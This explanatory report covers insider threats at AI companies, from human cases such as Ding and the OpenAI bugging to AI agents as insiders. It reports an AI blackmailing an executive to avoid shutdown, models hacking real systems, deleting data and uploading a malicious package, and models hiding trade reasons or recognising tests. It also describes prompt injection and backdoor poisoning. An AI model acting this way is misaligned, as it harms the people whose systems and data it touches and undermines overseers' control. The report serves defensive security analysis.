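# How AI companies organise security against insiders, human and AI

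## What is an insider threat at an AI company?

An insider threat is a danger to an organisation from someone who has or had authorised access to it, such as an employee, a contractor or a former colleague who remembers how the systems work. Governments and companies have worked on the problem for decades. It is more acute for the developers of the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, partly because some of their most valuable secrets are short enough to pass on in conversation. These companies also face a new form of the threat from AI agents, which are AI models that pursue a task over many steps using tools such as a code editor, a terminal or a browser. Agents now do a good deal of the work inside these companies, and they need access to do it.

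### Who counts as an insider

The usual definition of an insider is based on access. *Defining Insider Threats*, a guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as any person who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. This includes a repairer with a badge and an engineer who left last year. The definition doesn't imply wrongdoing, and nearly everyone it covers is harmless. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), which applies ideas from personnel security to AI, uses the word only for a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. The broader definition is more useful to a security team, which has to decide who gets access before anyone has betrayed its trust.

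Insider threat and insider risk are also separate terms. Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) uses "insider threat" for the person or group likely to do harm, and "insider risk" for the likelihood and impact of harm from anything an insider does or fails to do. The US Department of Commerce adds that the insider may act "wittingly or unwittingly". Insider risk is the chance that an insider, knowingly or not, uses their access to cause harm. A company has this risk from its first hire, even if no one on the staff ever intends harm.

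All these definitions describe the insider as a person. Martin and Mercer point out that theirs works just as well for AI if "person" is replaced with "entity". The same change to the broad definition makes an insider a person or AI agent with authorised access to an organisation's systems, premises or information. Most official texts have not made this change. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a memo from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found that most US government insider-threat frameworks still refer to a person or to personnel. CISA revised its mitigation guide in September 2026, but according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*, the new passages on AI covered its use to manipulate or deceive and did not assess its wider role in insider incidents.

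People with access cause harm for different reasons, and what might have stopped them depends largely on the reason. A malicious insider acts for gain or out of a grievance, such as a missed promotion. A careless one knows the rules and ignores them, for instance by holding a secure door open for a stranger or putting off a security update. CISA treats pure accidents, like sending a confidential document to a mistyped address, as a separate type. A manipulated insider does an outsider's work, with or without knowing it. Martin and Mercer put intention and outside influence on two different scales, which seems right, because an outsider can influence people who know what is happening, such as an employee being blackmailed, and people who don't, such as one who talks too freely to a friendly stranger at a conference.

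Martin and Mercer judge that the insiders who can do the most damage are those recruited and directed by a capable outside power, such as a hostile state. They also observe that most known insiders turned only after they joined. Screening at hiring can do little about those people.

### Three adversaries

The familiar kind of insider is human. Linwei Ding copied confidential files about Google's AI supercomputers to a personal cloud account while working there as a software engineer. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reported that a judge threw out his seven convictions for economic espionage in August 2026, but that his seven convictions for theft of trade secrets stand.

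A compromised agent is an agent that an attacker has manipulated or taken over. The simplest method is prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. For example, an engineer might ask a coding agent to summarise a bug report from a member of the public. The report contains a line telling the agent to paste the contents of a private folder into its reply, and the agent does so without anyone having broken in. As SecurityInfoWatch's *Why AI Is Becoming the Enterprise’s Most Dangerous Insider* notes, such agents act under legitimate identities, so the record shows an approved account doing things it had permission to do. An attacker can also act much earlier, by planting material in the model's training data so that a particular trigger later sets off harmful behaviour.

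A misaligned agent acts against what its developer or operator intended, without an outsider directing it. Martin and Mercer cite a test in which a language model, acting as a stock trader, received an inside tip and traded on it although it had information that management disapproved of insider trading. It then consistently left the real reason for the trade out of its reports to its manager. Martin and Mercer caution that one can explain such results without assuming that the model meant to deceive as a person would. For a security team, the explanation matters less than the act, because insider risk includes harm done without malice.

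Pistillo and colleagues list further behaviours that researchers have seen in tests, including sabotage and covert attempts to access a restricted tool. They acknowledge that models that misbehave in a contrived test may not do so in real use. They argue for planning for such behaviour anyway, because agents now have so much access and can use it so independently.

A compromised agent and a misaligned one could look identical in a log, but they call for different responses. If the agent was compromised, the company has an attacker to trace and, in the bug-report case, a hostile text to remove, after which the agent should work as before. A misaligned agent has no attacker behind it, and the fault may be present in every running copy of the same model. Agents also make ordinary mistakes, and one that accidentally posts a confidential file to the wrong channel is more like the careless employee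 than either adversary.

### What an AI developer protects

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. They are the asset that outsiders worry about most, because anyone who copies them can run the model without doing any research of their own. *AI security*, a guide from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that thieves could also produce versions without the original safeguards.

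*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, defines algorithmic insights as novel techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve AI systems. They include model architectures, ways of cleaning training data, and ways of running a finished model more cheaply. The definition excludes model weights, raw datasets and anything already public.

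Another asset is the infrastructure, which includes the chips, networks and software a company uses to train its models and the evaluation systems it uses to test them before release. Ding's files concerned the training infrastructure. Like any other online business, an AI developer also holds customer data, which in its case includes whatever people and firms type into a chatbot or give to an agent, from medical worries to unreleased source code.

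Research integrity, the least tangible item, means that the training data, code and test results are what the staff believe them to be. An insider can damage it without stealing anything. Someone who secretly adds the right examples to the training data could give a model a backdoor (a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour) or what 80,000 Hours calls a secret loyalty (a lasting tendency to work toward an attacker's goals). Developers increasingly use AI to build the next generation of AI, so a misaligned agent on such a project could shape its own successors.

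Brass-Gershovich and colleagues deal almost entirely with theft and leaks, and touch on integrity only where it overlaps with those. Their findings are a good guide to how secrets get out, but a much weaker one to how an insider might corrupt the company's work.

### Why ideas are harder to guard than weights

Weights are files, so a company can decide where to store them. RAND's earlier framework for protecting weights has five levels. From the second level up, it requires developers to keep weights only on servers, never on laptops, which eliminates whole categories of attack.

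An insight such as a new training recipe exists as code on several machines, a design document, a chat thread, perhaps slides for the executives, and knowledge in the heads of a dozen researchers. An attacker can copy the code, steal the document or get a researcher to talk. Internal deployment, a developer's use of its own models inside the company, including unreleased ones, adds another path. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with broad access to the company's code might show restricted material to an employee who has no clearance for it. That could happen without anyone intending harm.

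Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design underlying today's language models, which is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. Other valuable ideas are too bulky to leak this way. A complete training pipeline, for instance, can run to tens of thousands of lines of code, which nobody memorises.

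Training methods are also valuable to thieves. Across language models from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Stolen weights give a thief one model they can use immediately, while a stolen training method can improve every model they train from then on, provided they have the chips, data and engineers. Without those, the method may be worth little to them except to sell.

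At a workshop for the RAND study in May 2025, 20 specialists in AI and security rated how feasible various attacks would be. The study lists 44 routes to an insight. Most carry over from the earlier work on weights, and six are new, including former employees, looking over someone's shoulder, and drawing information out of people in conversation. The participants were most concerned about human intelligence, which means recruiting, pressuring and deceiving people. These are a small group's opinions about what attackers could do, and they don't show how often each route has led to a loss. One recent case fits the pattern, however. In October 2026 prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with trying to intercept conversations through a recording device hidden in a conference room. *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported that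 the company had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data.

The RAND report's main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people, ideally none, hold all of it. At the lower security levels, this requires little more than sharing sensitive work only with the teams that need it. At the top level, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. AI research often advances by combining ideas from different areas, so the strictest version would hinder the research it is meant to protect.

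### What a security organisation does

Suppose an engineer opens another project's folder of training recipes and starts copying it to a personal cloud account. The company has several chances to prevent or limit the loss.

Access control comes first because it determines whether someone can open a file at all. Its guiding rule is least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the access its task needs. A stricter form grants sensitive permissions just in time for a particular job and withdraws them afterwards. Logging records which account opened which file, from which machine and when. It does not stop anyone by itself, but without it nobody could later establish what was taken.

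Detection means searching that record for signs of trouble. Some tools look for marked files leaving the company. Others, called user and entity behaviour analytics, model each account's usual activity and raise an alert when the account departs from it. An alert doesn't prove wrongdoing, so somebody has to investigate. The engineer may have changed teams on Thursday and be breaking a rule about cloud storage out of haste. When the subject is an employee, an insider risk team usually investigates with the legal and personnel departments. CISA recommends a similar mix, plus operations staff, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New CISA Guidance Targets Insider Threat Risks*.

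Response is what the company does after it detects a problem, such as suspending the account, recovering the files and, in a serious case, dismissing the person or calling the police. Companies often call the whole function that watches for, investigates and contains suspicious activity "detection and response". Some of these steps need a decision from more senior staff, and passing a warning to people with the authority to act on it is called escalation. The steps are similar for an AI agent, except that the team can stop the agent and revoke its credentials without following personnel procedures or consulting an employment lawyer.

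Much of corporate security is designed to keep strangers out. Firewalls block unknown connections, and passwords and login codes verify a user's identity. The engineer in the example passes all these checks legitimately. Disk encryption protects a laptop's data if the laptop is stolen, but not once its owner has logged in. Martin and Mercer list insiders' other advantages: they have the organisation's trust, they know its security arrangements, and they may have authority over colleagues who would otherwise object. They say conventional cyber security is necessary but not sufficient against outside attacks on AI systems, and does not solve the problem of AI insiders at all.

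Insiders are also harder to detect than outsiders, whose mere presence on the network is suspicious. An insider's theft can consist entirely of actions that hundreds of colleagues perform every day. In SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar*, Mika Aalto, who runs a security training company, describes detecting insider threats as finding "needles in boxes of needles".

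The outer defences are still worthwhile, since an attacker who steals an employee's password gets the employee's access. But RAND's scale of attackers puts a lone insider, such as a senior researcher, in the same class as a team of ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million to spend on a single break-in. The insider has far less money and skill but starts with legitimate access, so robust protection against either takes a comparable investment.

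## What have human insiders done at AI companies?

Only a few insider cases at AI developers have become public in any detail. The oldest ended in the conviction of former Google engineer Linwei Ding. Later, xAI brought a civil suit against an engineer who was leaving for a rival. The most recent case, over a recording device in an OpenAI conference room, has not yet gone to trial.

### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputers

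Ding joined Google in 2019, where he had access to confidential information about the hardware and software in its supercomputing data centres. According to NDTV Profit, prosecutors said he uploaded files to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. The files covered Google's own AI chips, the software that joins thousands of them into one machine, and a custom networking card. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left the company, he downloaded the material to his own computer.

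Prosecutors have at different times said that the former Google engineer copied more than 500 files and more than 1,000. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026), which relies on earlier Reuters coverage, gives a total of about 14,000 pages, 105 of them containing trade secrets. If that is right, less than one per cent of the pages he copied held trade secrets, and a security team looking at the uploads would have had to find those pages among a great deal of routine engineering paperwork.

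Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* recounts the prosecution's version of Ding's dealings with two Chinese companies while he worked at Google. Some months after the uploads began, Rongshu, a young technology company, offered him the job of chief technology officer, and he was soon sitting in on its investor meetings. In 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan. In one document, Zhisuan described his experience with Google's computing platform and proposed to "replicate and upgrade it". He did not tell Google about either company. While he was in China promoting Zhisuan, an intern used his Google badge to make it seem that he was at the office.

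An insider risk team, which several AI developers now have, would try to connect signs such as undisclosed outside work, foreign travel and someone else using an employee's badge. Google connected such signs late in the case of Ding, who resigned in December 2023. The Associated Press (2024) reported that he had appeared for a Chinese company at a conference in Beijing. According to the indictment, Google learned of that appearance within days of his resignation, then searched his network activity and found the uploads, about 19 months after the first one.

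At trial the defence argued that many Google employees and contractors could see many of the same documents, and that nobody had shown any commercial use of them. The jury rejected this argument. The first claim still matters for designing access controls, because if it is true, Google had not applied least privilege to the material, and Ding could open it with his ordinary access.

The jury convicted Ding in January 2026. Judge Vince Chhabria later overturned the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended, when he copied the files, that the Chinese government would benefit. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". At sentencing on 1 September, he called it a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, although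 the first comes from a ruling about collusion with a state and the second from a sentencing for theft. Chhabria imposed 12 months minus one day in prison, against a standard range of zero to six months. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

### Xuechen Li and xAI

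xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot and now part of SpaceX, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in August 2025. The company alleged in its complaint that Li, who had worked on Grok and so had access to confidential material about it, copied files from a company laptop to a personal storage system in late July, shortly before resigning to take a job at OpenAI. xAI said that it discovered the copying on 11 August in a review of logs from its security software. That is a little over two weeks, far quicker than Google managed with Ding, but Li had already left.

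In September 2025 a federal judge temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI. Such an order limits possible damage while a case continues, but doesn't settle whether the allegations are true.

### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, a team that searches OpenAI's offices for surveillance equipment swept an executive conference room in San Francisco. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting bug in office* (2026), a New York Times report published by Khaleej Times, says the team found a recording device in a USB port on the back of the television. The device was about the size of a thumb and wrapped in a wad of toilet paper. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) adds that OpenAI determined the device was installed around 28 September and found its contents encrypted.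 Meetings in the room often covered unpublished research, product plans and the company's dealings with governments.

On 9 October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen who had worked as an engineer on OpenAI's product team since July 2025. He has pleaded not guilty, and the claims below about his conduct are allegations.

Alfozan was not authorised to enter the room, which only executives and their assistants could book, but he had an employee's access to the offices and internal tools. Prosecutors allege in the complaint that he used a workplace productivity tool to ask about building addresses, meeting rooms, their capacities and calendars, meetings with external partners, and where "leadership and exec" sat. The AZB's *FBI Arrests Former OpenAI Engineer Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* describes the tool as an AI agent and dates the queries to roughly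 the month up to 16 September. Prosecutors later said he had also asked an internal tool about meetings with Saudi Arabia's communications ministry and with Humain, the Saudi state's AI company, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*.

An employee might ask almost any of these questions for an innocent reason, such as booking a room for a visitor. The RAND study warned that internal assistants might reveal restricted material, but in this case the tool was allegedly used to gather ordinary facts that were useful in combination.

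The second set of queries is harder to explain innocently. It came from a chatbot account associated with Alfozan's wife, which prosecutors say shared several identifiers with his own. Help Net Security's *OpenAI engineer arrested for allegedly trying to eavesdrop on executive meetings* reports that between 24 and 30 September someone used the account to ask about building, installing, concealing and remotely operating an audio recorder. Prosecutors allege that the prompts on 27 and 28 September included technical details specific to the device that OpenAI later found. These details are important to the case because no camera recorded the installation, but the defence might well dispute that Alfozan wrote the prompts.

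OpenAI said that its most advanced models helped investigators analyse copies of the device's data, and that this analysis led to a particular employee. The models' contribution is hard to judge from outside because the only account comes from OpenAI, which sells them. More conventional evidence also points to Alfozan. Office cameras recorded him near the room nearly a dozen times in September, The Korea Times reported. OpenAI then put a camera inside the room, and on 5 October, according to the FBI, it filmed him walking in and checking behind the television. The same day, security staff opened an unattended bag in another room and found his wallet, identification and a second, similar device.

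OpenAI gradually limited Alfozan's access to systems and offices, then suspended it, put him on leave and took back his equipment. It fired him on the day of the arrest, having agreed the timing with the FBI so as not to disrupt the investigation. A suspect who keeps some access can do more harm, and on 5 October Alfozan could evidently still get into a room that he had no right to enter. But if the company had locked him out on the day of the sweep, investigators would not have had the footage of him looking behind the television.

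#### What was lost

OpenAI gave its assurance about weights, source code and customer data on 13 October, four days after the arrest. The Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had also recovered no files from the device's memory card. This was reassuring about those assets, but OpenAI's assurance did not cover conversations, which are what a microphone records.

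Six weeks later, in a filing of 23 November, prosecutors said they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*. Dozens were recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI throughout September, and many of those involved "what may be trade secrets", prosecutors said. Some had AI-generated transcripts, and he appeared to have uploaded at least some recordings to Dropbox. Prosecutors also said his phone held a photograph of what looked like a term sheet, marked confidential, for a partnership between OpenAI and another company.

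If the filing is accurate, the alleged eavesdropping had been going on for weeks before the sweep. A device installed on 28 September and found two days later can't have made the recordings from earlier in the month, so they must have been made by some other means.

#### The dispute over motive

Senior US officials presented the arrest as a matter of national security, but the complaint does not allege spying. In October prosecutors said Alfozan had been in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who tried to recruit him for an AI project. They left open whether he wanted to help a foreign government, improve his own business prospects, or both, as The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* reported. Prosecutors also pointed to his one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October. His lawyers replied that he had a US citizenship interview on 6 November,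 and later said he had no special or covert ties to the Saudi government.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that the defence said in its motion for his release that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. The government's filing about the audio files was part of its effort to keep him in custody, so both sides were describing the evidence to support their position on his detention. The indictment of 27 October charges him only with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison.

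Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered the Saudi engineer held in October, then released him in late November on a $1 million bond. AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) quotes Tse as saying that, for the moment, there was "no spy story" before the court. The trial is expected in January, according to The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026). Prosecutors have said the investigation continues and could lead to more serious charges.

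### What the public cases leave out

These cases became public because a company noticed something, identified a person and went to the police or to court. Thefts that go unnoticed, or that end in a quiet resignation or a private settlement, produce no such case. Some disputes that make the news belong in a different category, such as OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, which it announced on the day of Alfozan's arrest.

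Companies have much discretion over what they disclose. In April 2023 OpenAI's leaders told staff and the board that a hacker had broken in, but not the public or the FBI. Portfolio's *Hiába takargatták, fény derült az OpenAI kényes titkára* (2024) reported that the leaders kept the breach private because the hacker had not reached customer or partner data and they saw no threat to national security. The story came out more than a year later. The hacker was an outsider, but a company could reason the same way about an employee, and could also want to avoid an employment dispute.

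Nobody can work out from the public cases how often insiders steal from AI companies. The detection times, from two days to 19 months, probably understate how long detection takes, because they come only from people who got caught. The cases also reveal little about which defences work best. For example, a sweep found one device at OpenAI, but there is no count of devices that sweeps have missed.

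The cases are better evidence of what is possible. Ding's conviction shows that an engineer could move confidential files out of Google for almost a year. If a jury accepts the allegations against Alfozan, that case would also show that an employee with no clearance for executive meetings could record them with a $24 circuit board.

These cases are much weaker evidence about foreign states. Martin and Mercer's most dangerous insider is one whom a capable outside power recruits and directs, and neither Ding nor Alfozan is a proven example. The closest precedent is from social media. In 2022 a jury found the former Twitter employee Ahmad Abouammo guilty of spying for Saudi officials who wanted to unmask critics. *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*, from the US Department of Justice, reports a further case that is still only alleged. Prosecutors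 accuse three engineers of taking secrets from Google and other firms and sending confidential data to places including Iran.

Such a list is not good evidence that foreign staff are the main danger, because it depends on which cases investigators pursue. The FBI's director described protecting American AI as one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities, so its investigators will look hardest at cases with a foreign connection. An employee who takes the same files to a local competitor may face a civil suit or nothing at all.

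Every case here also concerns copying or recording. None involves an employee accused of corrupting training data or planting a backdoor in a model. Perhaps nobody has tried, or perhaps nobody has been caught, since this kind of sabotage is harder to notice. A stolen file can turn up in a personal account or a rival's product, but a few altered training examples stay inside the company among millions of others, and nobody may ever have a reason to check them.

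## Why treat a company's own AI agents as possible adversaries?

The argument for planning against AI agents doesn't depend on what they want. An agent has no career to advance, whereas Linwei Ding had his own company to build with Google's files. But agents hold credentials and broad access, and they act with little supervision. Nobody can yet verify that they are aligned, and outsiders can manipulate them. A sensible company wouldn't trust a contractor like that with its secrets, and the same reasoning applies to an AI agent.

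### The argument step by step

Agents, like engineers, get broad access because they can't do much of the work without it. Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 says staff were using the model across research, model training, security and the safeguards on released products. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that by early April the company's use of autonomous agents had reached a scale that traditional approaches to access and monitoring "weren't built for".

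Some of these agents have no human operator. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz relays the policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that Claude now "leads" 26 per cent of AI development tasks. People may check an agent's work only much later or in part. In April 2026 a Claude model gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems during a security test, and nobody noticed for roughly three months, according to a letter to Anthropic from the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas congressman. In August Anthropic found a similar incident from January. At the time it generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts after the fact. It was already monitoring its internal coding agents more systematically, so the three-month delay is weak evidence of how long an everyday coding agent could misbehave unnoticed.

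Anthropic's view of the danger depends heavily on supervision. The company considers serious sabotage very unlikely as long as models can't reliably do complex technical work and people review and revise their output. It would consider such sabotage highly plausible if models routinely carried out major technical projects with as little oversight as a senior engineer gets, though this would also depend on the models' goals and the monitoring.

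A model that passes a developer's tests may still behave differently when the stakes are real. In a September 2026 assessment of the break-ins, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe. Models may also recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic's researchers have a tool that translates part of a model's internal activity into ordinary language. According to *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (Graves, 2026), the tool's output suggested that two Claude models recognised tests more often than their written answers indicated.

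Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that current methods do not strongly support claims that a model has no hidden bad tendencies. Those methods include capability evaluations and auditing games, in which researchers try to find a flaw that colleagues have trained into a model. Redwood notes that Anthropic was only "moderately confident" that its Claude Mythos Preview model had no unknown tendencies that would add to the risk. This is a criticism of the evidence, and a model could be well behaved even if nobody could prove it.

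An attacker can get even a well-aligned agent to work for them, through a prompt injection or material planted in its training data. In its February report, Anthropic says it has measures against deliberate sabotage of training but cannot definitively rule it out. By August, the company was planning for the possibility that its own models would hack their way out of its systems, and that attackers would break in using misappropriated models, whether Anthropic's or others'.

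The four conditions matter most in combination. An agent without credentials can do little damage even if nobody watches it, and close supervision lets a company tolerate some doubt about an agent's alignment. One practical reason to start with security is that a company can decide how much access and supervision its agents get, whereas verifying alignment is an unsolved scientific problem. Anthropic adds that security controls can fail too, and that Claude should behave appropriately when they do.

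### The Apollo memo

In their June 2026 memo for Apollo Research, Pistillo and colleagues made a version of this argument to the US government. They wrote it for agencies and contractors that use AI models in sensitive work, but most of the reasoning also applies to the companies that build the models.

Pistillo and colleagues break insider risk into two elements, authorised access and an action that can damage national security. AI models increasingly have authorised access. The Pentagon runs them on classified networks. Its GenAI.mil platform has more than 1.3 million users, who can create agents authorised to work with some of the department's most sensitive unclassified data.

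For the second element, the memo takes behaviour researchers have seen in tests and matches it to offences the government already recognises. A model that secretly reports its employer to outsiders could be committing a leak. One that copies its own weights elsewhere could be stealing government property. An accidental disclosure would be what officials call a spill. Pistillo and colleagues conclude that the insider risk from AI models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by people.

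This is convincing as a claim about types of harm, because a leaked file does the same damage whether a clerk or an agent sent it. The claim doesn't cover how often agents leak files, and the memo has little evidence on that beyond tests and occasional anomalies in real use. At one point the memo goes further and describes AI models themselves as "functionally indistinguishable from human personnel". That is much harder to defend, because an agency can run a thousand copies of a model, pause them and examine their internal activity, none of which it can do with a member of staff.

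The memo also suggests that AI models may currently pose a higher risk than people do, because agencies already have programmes to detect and deal with human insiders, while most of the rules behind those programmes overlook AI. By this reasoning, the agencies' lack of preparation would create the higher risk, even if the models were no more dangerous than the staff.

Pistillo and colleagues make three main recommendations:

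- Agencies should test models adversarially in the particular setting where they will work, to find out whether they can and would misuse their access.
- They should monitor models continuously, report attempts at misaligned action and block them promptly.
- They should adopt control measures, and keep strengthening them, that prevent harm even from a model that gets past the tests and the monitoring.

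They also want a formal programme that defines in advance which behaviour disqualifies a model from access, and how to contain the model, revoke its authority and review the case. Much of this resembles how the government treats staff with security clearances, whom it vets continuously. Graves, a scholar of intelligence, also wants agencies to recheck models periodically, because the training process and the threats change after an agency first approves a model.

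### Insiders' access, outsiders' numbers

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, thinks AI agents combine the hardest parts of two security problems. In *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans*, he begins with how a company like Facebook protects itself from its users. Nothing a user types into a new post must ever let them read a stranger's private messages. Software has to enforce that rule automatically because there are too many users for staff to check each one. Users also need only a few narrow kinds of access, so the company can block everything else.

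Facebook can't treat its engineers this way, because they need to change the code and sometimes to work directly on machines that hold user data. Instead, a second engineer approves sensitive commands or reviews new code before it runs near private data. This is practical because there are far fewer engineers than users. Engineers also can't keep probing the defences until something works, because the company can fire anyone it catches or have them arrested.

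Shlegeris argues that agents doing engineering work will need an engineer's access but, like users, will outnumber the people defending the system. If he is right, other people's attention, the main defence against human insiders, will be scarce when access is broadest. He found that security staff at AI companies often expected to treat agents as outsiders and confine them to a small, locked-down set of tools. He doubts this will last if companies want agents to do real research, though he says he isn't sure.

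Several readers with backgrounds in corporate IT disagreed in the comments. One guessed that a company could get at least 80 per cent of the benefit from 20 per cent of the access. Another pointed out that an agent can ask permission for each row of a database, a task so tedious that a person made to do it a thousand times would quit. Other commenters replied that companies will be tempted to hand whole projects to agents anyway, because doing so is cheaper and probably works better.

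Anthropic's actions in 2026 give some support to both sides. It reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems containing weights or customer data, so a company can evidently withdraw some access while its use of agents grows. But it did so after concluding that its exposure was growing faster than its defences.

Commenters also pointed out a difference between human and AI insiders that access rules alone don't address. A company can dismiss one of a hundred developers who keeps pushing insecure code and lose one per cent of the team, but if one of a hundred agents running on the same model does it, any fix to the model affects all hundred. One commenter added that an accountant and an electrician would find it much easier to conspire against a client if they shared a brain. Having some agents check others is likewise less reassuring when they are copies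 of the same model.

Misalignment could also appear after deployment, much as most known human insiders turned against their employers only after they were hired. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* describes how an agent with an ambitious long-term goal might pass it on through text that other agents read. Redwood considers this quite unlikely now, because current models are poor at stealth and long-term planning. It would matter more for agents that share notes or memory, because a flaw in one conversation could spread to others.

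### From staged blackmail to real break-ins

Experiments from June 2025 made AI insiders a familiar idea. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude control of an email account at a fictional company. Messages in the account showed that an executive named Kyle planned to shut Claude down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude emailed Kyle, threatening to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

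The researchers then tested 16 leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other developers in similar set-ups. Most showed some tendency to blackmail. In other scenarios, models leaked confidential information. Anthropic called this behaviour "agentic misalignment".

The scenario was highly artificial. The researchers invented the company and the deadline, and put the compromising facts where the model would find them. They also gave it a goal, a threat to that goal and an obvious way to act. A real inbox rarely contains all of these at once, so a company can't use the results to estimate how often its agents would do such things in normal work. But the results show that models from several developers would sometimes choose a harmful option that nobody had asked for.

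One explanation Anthropic has offered is that the models had been trained on decades of fiction in which machines resist being switched off, and were continuing a familiar story. In May 2026 the company reported a blackmail rate "near zero" for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It had also found that training a model on the reasons for good behaviour worked much better than training it on examples. This is real progress on a specific failure, but success on such a famous test might be a poor guide to how a model behaves in other situations, and later events gave grounds for caution.

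In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. It has since counted four incidents, all in security exercises built by the same outside partner. The models had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. As is normal in such tests, the models ran without the cyberattack safeguards that released versions have.

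In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository where programmers get most of their Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was not.

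Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise covered it because the company had the same name as the fictional target. The model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased research model stopped when it realised that the systems were real, but that may have been luck, since it usually kept attacking when researchers reran the episode from earlier points.

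The models were working in an outside partner's test environment and did not misuse access to Anthropic's own systems, so these weren't strictly insider incidents. But they are evidence of what models may do with an opportunity nobody meant to give them, which is also the worry about agents inside a company. The incidents weren't unique to Anthropic's models, since OpenAI's models broke out of a sealed test environment in the same month.

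Anthropic built a simulated version of this kind of exercise in which the only solution lay outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. In simulated replays of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying these results to the real world. Even so, a security team has good reason to take a 30 per cent rate in its own company's tests seriously.

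### How Anthropic rates the risk

Anthropic has published regular assessments of the risk that its models will sabotage the organisations using them. It defines sabotage as an AI model using its access to manipulate or tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions in a way that raises the risk of a later catastrophe. The February 2026 report considers eight ways this could happen. For example, an agent might do deliberately poor work on safety research, hide a backdoor in code, poison the training data of future models, or set up an unauthorised copy of itself inside the company.

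Anthropic's risk rating has risen over the past year. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk very low but not fully negligible, and the report on Opus 4.6 reached almost the same conclusion. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for earlier models. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) then raised the overall rating from very low to low, citing the recent security incidents, as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported. Anthropic kept that rating when it released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

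Anthropic justified the February rating by saying that its training gave models little incentive to develop dangerous goals and that its tests had found none. It also thought Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals, and too limited to carry out an ambitious plan while the company was monitoring it. It admitted that no single argument for the model's good intentions was sufficient. It was less confident about ruling out bad behaviour that appears only in particular situations, and roughly that kind of behaviour emerged that summer.

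Outside reviewers have mostly accepted the ratings but doubted some of the reasoning. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed with the rating for Opus 4.6 but found several of the supporting claims weak. It was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That evidence isn't available for models kept inside the company, such as "Model 2", a more powerful model that Anthropic has no plans to release.

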